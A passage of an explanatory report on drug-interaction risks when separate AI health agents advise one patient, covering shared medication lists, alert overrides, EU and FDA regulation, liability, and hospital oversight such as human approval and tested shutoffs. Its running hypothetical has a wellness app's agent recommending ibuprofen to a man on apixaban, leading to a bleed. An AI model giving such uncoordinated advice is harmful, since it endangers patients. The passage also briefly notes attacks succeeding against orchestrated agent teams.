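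Coverage is patchier in the United States, where most of the consumer agents described earlier operate. Regenstrief Institute's *How clinicians make real world decisions about drug drug interactions* points out that when several health systems prescribe for one patient, their records typically remain separate. ChatGPT's link to medical records and Doctronic's link to a pharmacy database give those agents more information, but don't by themselves record the agents' advice where the next agent will see it.

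### What shared lists have achieved

The strongest evidence that a shared list can stop harmful combinations comes from the introduction of PharmaNet in July 1995. Researchers counted a prescription for an opioid or a benzodiazepine as inappropriate if the patient had filled one for at least 30 tablets of the same drug within the previous seven days, from a different doctor and a different pharmacy. Within six months, the share of prescriptions that were inappropriate fell by 32.8% for opioids and 48.6% for benzodiazepines among people on social assistance, and by similar amounts among people aged 65 or over.

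Doctors could not use PharmaNet at first, so the researchers credited pharmacists with the change, according to a passage quoted in Drug Policy Facts' *Effect of Implementation of PDMP*. This is close to the problem of separate agents. Two doctors could each write a reasonable prescription, and a pharmacist could now see both. But recognising the same drug twice is much easier than judging an interaction. The study also followed one province over time and counted prescriptions, not injuries, so it can't show how many patients avoided harm.

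A shared list can include supplements, as one in Norway did. *Implementation of a shared medication list in primary care* (Josendal, Bergmo and Granas, 2021) covers home-care patients in Oslo who received their medicines in ready-packed bags. It compares the GP's list with the home-care service's list before and after a shared electronic list replaced paper and fax. Among 100 patients, the number of discrepancies fell from 389 to 122. Among 89 patients in a neighbouring district without the shared list, it fell only from 521 to 503. Supplements had been the products most often missing from GPs' lists, and none were missing after the change.

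The GPs had also reviewed their patients' medicines before the change, which may explain some of the improvement. Two lists can also agree with each other but differ from what the patient takes. This is a bigger concern for the man who packs his own pillbox than for patients who receive their pills in labelled bags.

### Errors that every agent shares

A shared record also means that every agent sees the same mistakes. If an entry wrongly shows that the man has stopped apixaban, all three agents may treat ibuprofen as safe for him. With separate lists, at least the heart clinic's agent would probably have the right information.

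Such errors are common in existing lists. *Assessing accuracy of an electronic provincial medication repository* (Price, Bowen and colleagues, 2012) compared 1,215 PharmaNet profiles with histories that hospital pharmacists had carefully taken from the patients. Only 16% of the profiles were accurate. The entries for ramipril were wrong in 9% of cases, but those for warfarin were wrong in 82%, largely because patients took warfarin at a different dose or time than recorded. For ibuprofen, paracetamol and aspirin, 86% of entries were wrong, mostly because patients had bought them without a prescription.

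A panel reviewed 660 of the inaccurate profiles and judged that 48% could lead to significant harm if someone prescribed from the profile alone. Clinicians don't usually do that, as Price and colleagues point out, but an AI agent with no other source might.

Danish medicine lists more often include medicines that patients have stopped taking than omit ones they still take. In *Medicines Reconciliation in the Emergency Department*, Andersen, Gemmer and colleagues (2022) found at least one discrepancy for 81 of 100 emergency patients. About 65% of the discrepancies were orders for medicines that the patient no longer used, and only 12% were missing orders. An old order can directly harm a patient because the hospital's prescribing system automatically copies active orders when the patient arrives.

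An outdated entry can also give false reassurance. Drugs for stomach acid were among those most often wrong in the Danish lists. If the man's record still listed one he had stopped taking, an agent might treat his stomach as protected and accept ibuprofen with apixaban.

These problems extend well beyond two countries. *Discrepancies in prescribed medications* concludes from several European primary care studies that patients and professionals disagree about 20–40% of prescribed medicines.

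The best reply to this objection is to make doubtful entries visible. In Denmark, lists that nobody had updated for at least 115 days had a 53% higher rate of discrepancies than those updated within 27 days. An agent could therefore ask the patient to confirm any old entry before relying on it. It should be able to mark an entry as doubtful, but only a clinician or pharmacist should remove a prescribed drug from the record. Otherwise, one agent's misunderstanding could hide an anticoagulant from all the others.

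Someone also needs to be responsible for keeping the list current. Danish GPs have no legal duty to update it, and Andersen and colleagues note that there is no national agreement on who should. A pharmacist takes about half an hour to check one patient's list. An agent could do the first interview and ask for a photograph of the patient's packets.

### Products that nobody enters

Supplements are harder to record than prescriptions because a shop usually has no reason to add a sale to a customer's medical record. Tools that do cover herbs often have another purpose. For example, the University of Pittsburgh's *AI-Infused Post-market Safety Monitoring System Covering All Marketed Drugs and Medicinal Plants* describes a prototype that looks for signs of harm across many patients' data but doesn't keep a list for each patient.

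But a record without supplements can still catch many of the dangers they create, because the agent recommending a supplement knows what it is about to recommend. Suppose the man's record contained only his prescriptions, and every agent read it:

- In March, the wellness app's agent would have found apixaban before it recommended St John's wort.
- In June, the mental-health agent would have found apixaban before it recommended sertraline. It would have missed the St John's wort.
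- In September, the wellness app's agent would have found apixaban, sertraline, ramipril and indapamide before it recommended ibuprofen.

Together, these checks would have covered six of his seven risky pairs and the three-drug risk to his kidneys. The benefit depends on the order of events. If he had already been taking ibuprofen when the clinic first prescribed apixaban, the clinic's agent would have found no conflict. A complete record would be better, but separate services can start reading prescriptions without one.

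### Warnings that people ignore

Finding a conflict helps only if someone acts on the warning, and doctors dismiss most warnings about interactions. HospiMedica's *Doctors issuing electronic prescriptions override most safety alerts* reports on 3.5 million American prescriptions from 2006, for which clinicians overrode more than 90% of interaction alerts. *Countrywide prevalence of critical drug interactions in Hungarian outpatients* cites a 2017 analysis that found an override rate of 68%. In that analysis, 62% of the overrides were judged appropriate and 38% inappropriate, so doctors wrongly dismissed about a quarter of all alerts (0.68 × 0.38 = 26%).

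A randomised trial in India suggests that less intrusive warnings can help. *Reducing Prescription Errors Through Information Intervention* (Shao, Choudhary and Majumdar, 2026) analysed 2.81 million prescriptions that about 1,700 doctors wrote between April and July 2022. In the last month of that period, the prescribing software highlighted serious interactions for about 470 randomly chosen doctors, who could ignore the warning without giving a reason.

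These doctors made 8.6% fewer interaction errors than they would have without the warnings, judging by the trend among the other doctors. The reduction was about 0.19 errors a day, from an average of 2.16. The 8.6% figure compares all the errors in the two groups, so it isn't the share of flagged errors that the doctors corrected.

Shao and colleagues conclude that doctors also learned to avoid dangerous pairs, because errors fell even among prescriptions they had not corrected. This is weak evidence of learning. A doctor corrects a prescription because it contains a flagged pair, so excluding the corrected ones lowers the error count even if nobody has learned anything. The number of uncorrected prescriptions without errors is a better measure, and it rose by 0.49 a day. But the doctors also saw about 0.48 more patients a day, which could explain much of the rise.

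The overall reduction is more convincing, since the researchers assigned the warnings at random. But it has limited relevance to a shared record, because the software checked only the drugs within the prescription a doctor was writing, and all the doctors worked in single-doctor clinics. More than 90% of the errors remained. The trial did not directly measure injuries, and *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, a systematic review, describes the effect of interaction-checking software on patients' outcomes as unproven.

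A shared record could make warnings more useful by giving the software more facts about the patient. Zheng and colleagues cite a 2024 randomised trial in intensive care, in which alerts tailored to each patient's circumstances reduced the use of high-risk combinations. They say clinicians override about 90% of untailored alerts.

Agents could also resolve many conflicts before a person sees them, for instance by recommending paracetamol instead of ibuprofen. They would need fixed interaction rules, like the checks that developers added to the six-agent pipeline, because a model without them may flag hundreds of harmless combinations. A person would then see only the conflicts with no easy alternative. For the man with the pillbox, that might be one question about how to treat his depression while he takes apixaban.

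### Privacy and who runs the check

A complete medication list reveals a lot about a person. If an acne app could read the man's record, its operator would learn that he takes an antidepressant. Patients who dislike this may leave products off the record, which recreates the gaps it was meant to close.

Australians control their own My Health Record, as *Digital Interventions to Save Lives From the Opioid Crisis* explains, and Swedish pharmacists need a patient's consent before the first automated check. These protections are reasonable, but an agent can't check a product that the patient has hidden from it.

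Alternatively, the record's operator could run the check. The acne app would submit the cream it is about to recommend and receive only "no conflict found" or "ask the pharmacist", without seeing the list. An app could still work out what the man takes by submitting one product after another, so the operator would have to limit and log its requests. The app would also be less able to choose a suitable alternative. This matters little for an acne cream, but an agent that prescribes for heart conditions or depression needs to read the full list.

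### One coordinating agent instead

A coordinating agent would centralize control further. Every other agent would send it proposals, which it would approve, change or reject before the patient received any advice. If it handled proposals one at a time, it would not approve the apixaban and ibuprofen at 10:01 without checking one against the other.

The main advantage of a coordinating agent is that it could weigh one treatment against another, which fixed interaction rules can't do. If the man's mental-health agent proposed sertraline, the coordinating agent could compare other antidepressants, ask about earlier bleeding and set out the options for his doctor. It could also apply one standard to his total risk.

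But a coordinating agent still needs an accurate list. If nobody tells it about the St John's wort, it will make the same mistake as the mental-health agent. Its errors would also affect every treatment, and attackers could target it. In the SafeAgents tests, attacks were more successful against centrally orchestrated teams. Competing companies would also have to let one agent overrule their advice, which is a much bigger concession than sharing a list.

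Norway uses a human version of this arrangement. All prescribers can read the shared list, but only the GP can update it. Two additions at 10:01 would both have to go through the GP, who could notice the conflict. This causes delays, because hospital doctors still write their own prescriptions, which stay off the list until the GP adds them. A coordinating agent could work faster, but the list would still be incomplete whenever an addition had to wait for a busy doctor's approval.

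For services run by separate companies, a shared record is a better first step than a coordinating agent, which would need the record anyway. Each company can start reading the record without giving a competitor authority over its advice, although someone may have to require companies to add their own recommendations. A hospital that controls all its agents could use both, with fixed rules to block clear dangers and a coordinating agent to prepare difficult cases for a pharmacist or doctor.

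No study seems to have compared a shared record with a coordinating agent on the same patients. A hospital could do so by testing each of the planted conflicts described earlier with the record alone, with the agent alone and with both. Some cases should include an outdated entry, a missing supplement or two entries added in the same minute. The hospital should also measure how much time staff spend on warnings.

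## Who is responsible for the combination

A shared record or a coordinating agent prevents harm only if somebody has a duty to use it. That duty is currently unclear, as the case of the man with the pillbox shows. In January, his heart clinic's agent renewed his apixaban. In September, the wellness app's agent, from a different supplier, recommended ibuprofen for his back. Suppose he takes the ibuprofen for five days and then goes to hospital with a bleeding stomach.

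The clinic had a duty to prescribe apixaban carefully, and the app's supplier can be expected to take care over its own advice. But neither EU nor US law clearly gives anyone the job of checking the two recommendations together.

### Three European laws and what each regulates

If the man lives in the European Union, three laws matter most. The AI Act sets duties for AI systems, and the Medical Device Regulation (MDR) does the same for products with a medical purpose. The Product Liability Directive determines when a manufacturer must pay for harm from a defective product.

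*The Pipeline Gap*, an August 2026 preprint, argues that each law regulates something narrower than a pipeline of connected tools. The AI Act applies to individual systems, and its strictest duties cover only those it classes as high-risk. The MDR does not cover tools without a medical purpose, such as billing software. The directive treats software as a product, but an injured person still has to identify a defective product. A clinic's scheduling, coding and referral tools could therefore all be lawful while nobody has to examine the loop between them. Most of the extra error in the simulated primary-care pipeline arose in that loop.

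The legal texts support most of this argument, but all three laws do mention combinations:

| Law | What it regulates | What it says about other products |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act | An AI system | Suppliers of high-risk systems must monitor them after release and, where relevant, analyse their interaction with other AI systems (Article 72) |
| MDR | A device, judged largely by the purpose its maker states | If the maker intends a device for use with other devices, the whole combination must be safe (Annex I) |
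| Product Liability Directive | A defective product | Courts must consider the foreseeable effect of other products that people can be expected to use with it (Article 7) |

The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* confirms that the last rule covers products connected to each other. A company that sells five linked tools as one product may also have to treat them as one AI system, because the Act's definition doesn't limit the number of parts. *The Pipeline Gap* is therefore too pessimistic about pipelines from a single supplier.

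Its argument is stronger when the products come from separate suppliers, because each of these duties falls on the maker of a single product. The MDR's rule on combinations applies when a maker intends devices to work together, and nobody intended that for the clinic's agent and the app.

### How far the argument applies to agents that recommend treatment

*The Pipeline Gap* is about administrative tools, many of which fall outside both the MDR and the AI Act's high-risk duties. Agents that recommend treatment are usually covered, because AI used in patient care typically counts as both a medical device and a high-risk system, according to Bird & Bird's *Liability of Healthcare AI Providers in the EU*. The clinic's agent probably falls under both laws.

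The app is harder to classify. The MDR does not cover software for lifestyle and well-being, and the app's maker may describe it that way. But recommending ibuprofen for back pain looks like treatment, however the maker describes the app. According to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, the European Commission has published draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk. These may settle some borderline cases.

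So the argument's point about regulating one product at a time applies to treatment agents, though its point about tools that escape regulation mostly does not. The man could still bleed even if both agents complied fully with both laws.

The high-risk duties also do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, postponed them:

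- They apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems listed in the Act's Annex III. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives examples such as AI used in employment or in deciding who can use essential services.
- They apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, which include medical devices. AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator, gives the same two dates.

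The clinic's agent would most likely fall under the later date, almost two years after a bleed in September 2026. Hogan Lovells' *EU liability landscape shifts as AI-enabled devices face diverging MDR, PLD rules* reports that the Commission has proposed taking medical devices out of the AI Act's scope, so the duties may never apply to the agent in their present form. If the proposal is adopted, the MDR would be the main safety law for such agents.

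### How the FDA would treat the two agents

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical software only if it counts as a device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out four criteria that software for clinicians must meet to fall outside that category:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing.
2. It works with ordinary medical information, such as a diagnosis or a laboratory result.
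3. It supports a clinician's decision without replacing or directing their judgement.
4. It lets the clinician review the basis for each recommendation.

Software that warns about drug interactions and duplicate prescriptions can qualify for exclusion from the definition of a medical device. The clinic's agent might therefore not be a device as long as a doctor reviews each renewal. If it renewed apixaban by itself, it would fail the third criterion for exclusion.

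Software that gives recommendations to patients meets the definition of a device, but the FDA does not enforce its rules against all such software. In *General Wellness* (2026), the agency states that it does not intend to examine low-risk products that only encourage a healthy lifestyle, such as by helping people sleep or manage stress. A product that gives treatment guidance is not exempt. The ibuprofen advice should therefore bring the app under device rules, but its maker may believe the app is exempt and submit nothing. The FDA would then have to discover the advice some other way.

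The wellness policy does not apply to dietary supplements such as St John's wort. A different part of the FDA regulates them, and companies can sell them without first proving that they work. One office might look at the app's claims and another at the tablets, without either considering the man's apixaban.

*Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026) explains that the law also excludes software for administrative support, patient records, and storing or transferring data. A shared medication list could therefore fall outside device law even when the agents that depend on it are covered.

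In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. Under the approach it describes, a device's risk would depend on how independently the software acts and how serious a wrong output would be. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* reports that the agency is considering tests inspired by the way doctors are examined and credentialed. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) lists ten areas these tests could cover, including knowledge of drug interactions and whether an agent stops for human approval before an irreversible action. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* reports that the agency is also considering whether ending advice to patients with "talk to your doctor" makes it any less directive.

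The tests would apply to the finished product that people use, which is better than testing only the language model inside it. But the clinic's agent and the app are separate products, so each could pass a drug interaction test using the list of medicines it received, and no test would check their combined advice.

In the discussion paper, the FDA asks whether systems that take several steps, use outside tools and leave less room for human review need extra oversight, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The paper does not propose separate rules for agents. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* says the paper is not even draft guidance. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) says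 formal policy could take months or years.

Utah's state pilots of AI prescribing rely mainly on physician review, which becomes lighter as services such as Doctronic and Nolla gain experience. This review can catch errors in one company's prescriptions, but it doesn't require the company's doctors to check what other agents have recommended.

### Why neither supplier may notice the harm

The hospital's emergency doctors would learn about the bleed first. They would record that the man takes apixaban and ibuprofen, and they might report a suspected reaction to the drugs. To connect the bleed with the software, they would also have to ask who suggested the ibuprofen.

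When a device may have contributed to a serious injury or death, US hospitals must tell its manufacturer, and they must also report deaths to the FDA. Manufacturers generally have 30 days to report either kind of event to the FDA. The report must identify the suspected device and its maker and describe what happened. It has a place for other medical products the patient was using, which could include both drugs, but it does not require a list of everyone who advised the patient.

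Some of these duties may not apply to the man's agents. If the clinic's agent is not a device, its supplier does not have to file a device report. The FDA also does not intend to enforce the reporting rules for low-risk wellness products, although the app should not count as one because it gave advice about ibuprofen.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to report serious incidents, usually within 15 days. It defines an incident mainly in terms of problems with a device, such as a malfunction, a user's error or inadequate instructions. If two agents from different manufacturers each gave reasonable advice based on the information they had, both manufacturers could conclude that they had nothing to report.

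People may also blame themselves. Xie and colleagues describe research in which people working with AI agents took responsibility for failures but credited the system with successes. The man might tell the hospital that he should have read the ibuprofen packet and never mention the app.

Even complete reports from both suppliers could hide the pattern. Suppose the clinic agent's supplier serves 100,000 people on anticoagulants, and 2,000 of them take ibuprofen for a month because the app recommends it. The bleeding study cited earlier found 17 major bleeds per 1,000 person-years without an NSAID and 45 with one. If the drug causes the whole difference:

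- The 2,000 people spend 2,000 × 1/12 ≈ 167 person-years on both drugs.
- Without ibuprofen, they would have about 2.8 major bleeds in that time (167 × 0.017).
- With it, they have about 7.5 (167 × 0.045), or nearly five more.

The clinic agent's supplier would expect about 1,700 major bleeds a year among all its patients, and chance alone could easily change that number by 40, so it would not notice five more. The app's supplier would have the same trouble, especially since it does not know which of its users take an anticoagulant. Someone who could identify the patients using both products would find seven or eight bleeds where they expected about three, which is still a small number but enough to justify an investigation.

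Xie and colleagues discuss secure logs that record what each agent did. These would help investigators reconstruct one patient's case, but two suppliers' logs would reveal this pattern only if somebody had permission to match them.

### What a hospital can control

A hospital has more power over its own agents than any outside regulator does. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* (2026), a guide for academic medical centres, recommends that hospitals list every AI tool that acts without approval for each step, then decide how much freedom each one can have. An agent that changes a medication list or places an order would need a person's approval every time, a detailed log, and a shutoff that staff have already tested.

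According to the guide, someone who clicks "approve" in under five seconds is not really overseeing anything, and a near-zero rate of rejected recommendations may be a warning sign. This fits the evidence on how often clinicians miss AI errors. But the guide's risk levels are illustrative, and it gives no data on how much harm its measures prevent.

One of its recommendations is to give each agent access only to the data it needs, which protects privacy and limits damage. But if a hospital applied this too strictly, an agent managing pain might not be able to see an anticoagulant prescribed by another department. It would be safer to let every agent that recommends medicines read the whole medication list, and to restrict which agents can change it.

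England's DCB0160 standard comes closer to covering combined systems. The 2018 version requires health organisations that introduce health software to appoint a clinician to oversee its safety and to keep a log of hazards. Because the standard covers how the software works in that organisation, the log is a natural place to record dangers that arise when two systems are connected.

None of these measures covers the app on the man's phone. His clinic can't inspect the app's logs or turn it off, and may not know that he uses it. But the clinic can prepare him for bad advice. If someone had told him in January never to take ibuprofen without asking, he might have ignored the app's recommendation in September. Such a warning is easy to give and doesn't require the app supplier's cooperation, but it only works if he remembers it eight months later.

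### Who would be liable for the bleed

The man's best claim is probably against the app's supplier. Its agent asked about ulcers and kidney disease but not about anticoagulants, and the supplier could easily have foreseen that a 71-year-old might take one. A claim against the clinic would be weaker, because the clinic's agent checked the drugs he was taking at the time, which did not include ibuprofen.

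In the EU, he would mainly rely on the Product Liability Directive. Clifford Chance's *AI-enabled medical devices* (2026) explains that the Commission withdrew its proposal for special AI liability rules, and that health products have no liability regime of their own. Under the directive, he would have to prove that the app was defective and that the defect caused his injury, but not that the supplier was careless.

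The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes this easier. A court can presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. If two suppliers are both liable for the same damage, he can claim all of it from either one. This partly answers *The Pipeline Gap* because he would not need to work out how much of the harm each product caused, but at least one product would still have to be defective.

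EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*, and it covers only products that reach the market after that date. An app already on sale in September would fall under the 1985 rules.

If the app had asked whether he took a blood thinner, and he had said no because he did not recognise the term, the app would be much harder to call defective. The clinic's agent would have done its job, and ibuprofen packets commonly warn people who take blood thinners. He might have no successful claim against anybody, even though his injury is the same. This version is an emergent failure in the strict sense, and it shows a basic limit of liability law, since he becomes less likely to receive compensation as each agent does its own job better.

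The outcome in the US would depend on state law. The patient would usually have to show that someone failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the bleed. Courts have not settled when software counts as a product, so strict product liability might not apply. Xie and colleagues describe a "many hands" problem, in which responsibility is spread across developers, hospitals and clinicians until no one is clearly at fault. Lawyers might then pursue the clinic's doctor, who is the easiest person to identify but had little chance to prevent the bleed.

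### New duties or existing ones

Supporters of new rules can point out that current duties don't ensure that anyone checks the combination. *The Pipeline Gap* calls for regulation of whole pipelines, and some of the work that Xie and colleagues review calls for formal rules that divide responsibility among developers, the organisations that use their systems, and clinicians. This seems practical for a designed team, because a hospital or supplier already controls the agents. The law could require it to test them together and to name a person who is responsible for the result.

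This is much harder to do for separate agents. A regulator could not reasonably make the app's supplier guarantee the safety of every other service its users might choose, and testing every combination of services would take an enormous number of runs. Small companies might leave the market, including some whose advice helps people who can't easily see a doctor.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports judging risk by a product's independence and the consequences of its errors, but asks that the framework exclude software that is not legally a device. It warns that badly calibrated rules could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. The warning is fair, although the Chamber represents companies that would bear the costs. But excluding non-device software would leave out some of the tools that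 connect one agent to another.

Companies are also holding back from products the FDA would regulate until the agency clarifies what it needs, according to Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer quoted in MedTech Dive: "No one really wants to be the guinea pig." If she is right, uncertainty may be pushing companies towards the products that receive the least scrutiny. The debate is still open. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that patients, healthcare providers and companies sent the FDA hundreds of comments on its discussion paper.

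The main alternative is to rely on clinicians, pharmacists and the courts. These safeguards already exist and can deal with combinations that no regulator predicted. A pharmacist might have asked the man about anticoagulants before selling him ibuprofen, but he bought it at a supermarket. Human reviewers also often miss problems even when they have the right information. Lawsuits come after the injury, and the threat of them may lead suppliers to add warnings to everything, which would make the important ones easier to ignore.

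The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a product's release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, which helps companies obtain FDA clearance, strongly supports this because testing before release covers only one version of a product. The argument is especially strong for combinations, since nobody can test an agent with services that do not exist yet. However, Lenz (2026) notes in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the FDA may need new legal powers for such monitoring and has been reluctant to make this trade in the past. Monitoring each product separately would also miss the five extra bleeds.

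A few narrower duties seem more promising than either approach alone. The law could require any agent that recommends a medicine or supplement to ask what else the patient takes, read the patient's shared record if one exists, and add its recommendation to it. Incident reports could record who or what recommended each product, and the law could let a public body link reports and user data from different suppliers. Companies would have to pay for the connections, and patients would have to accept that one more organisation could see their data. No country appears to have tried these duties together, so their benefits are also unproven. But they would give the emergency doctor a reason to ask the man where the ibuprofen advice came from, and a place to report the answer.
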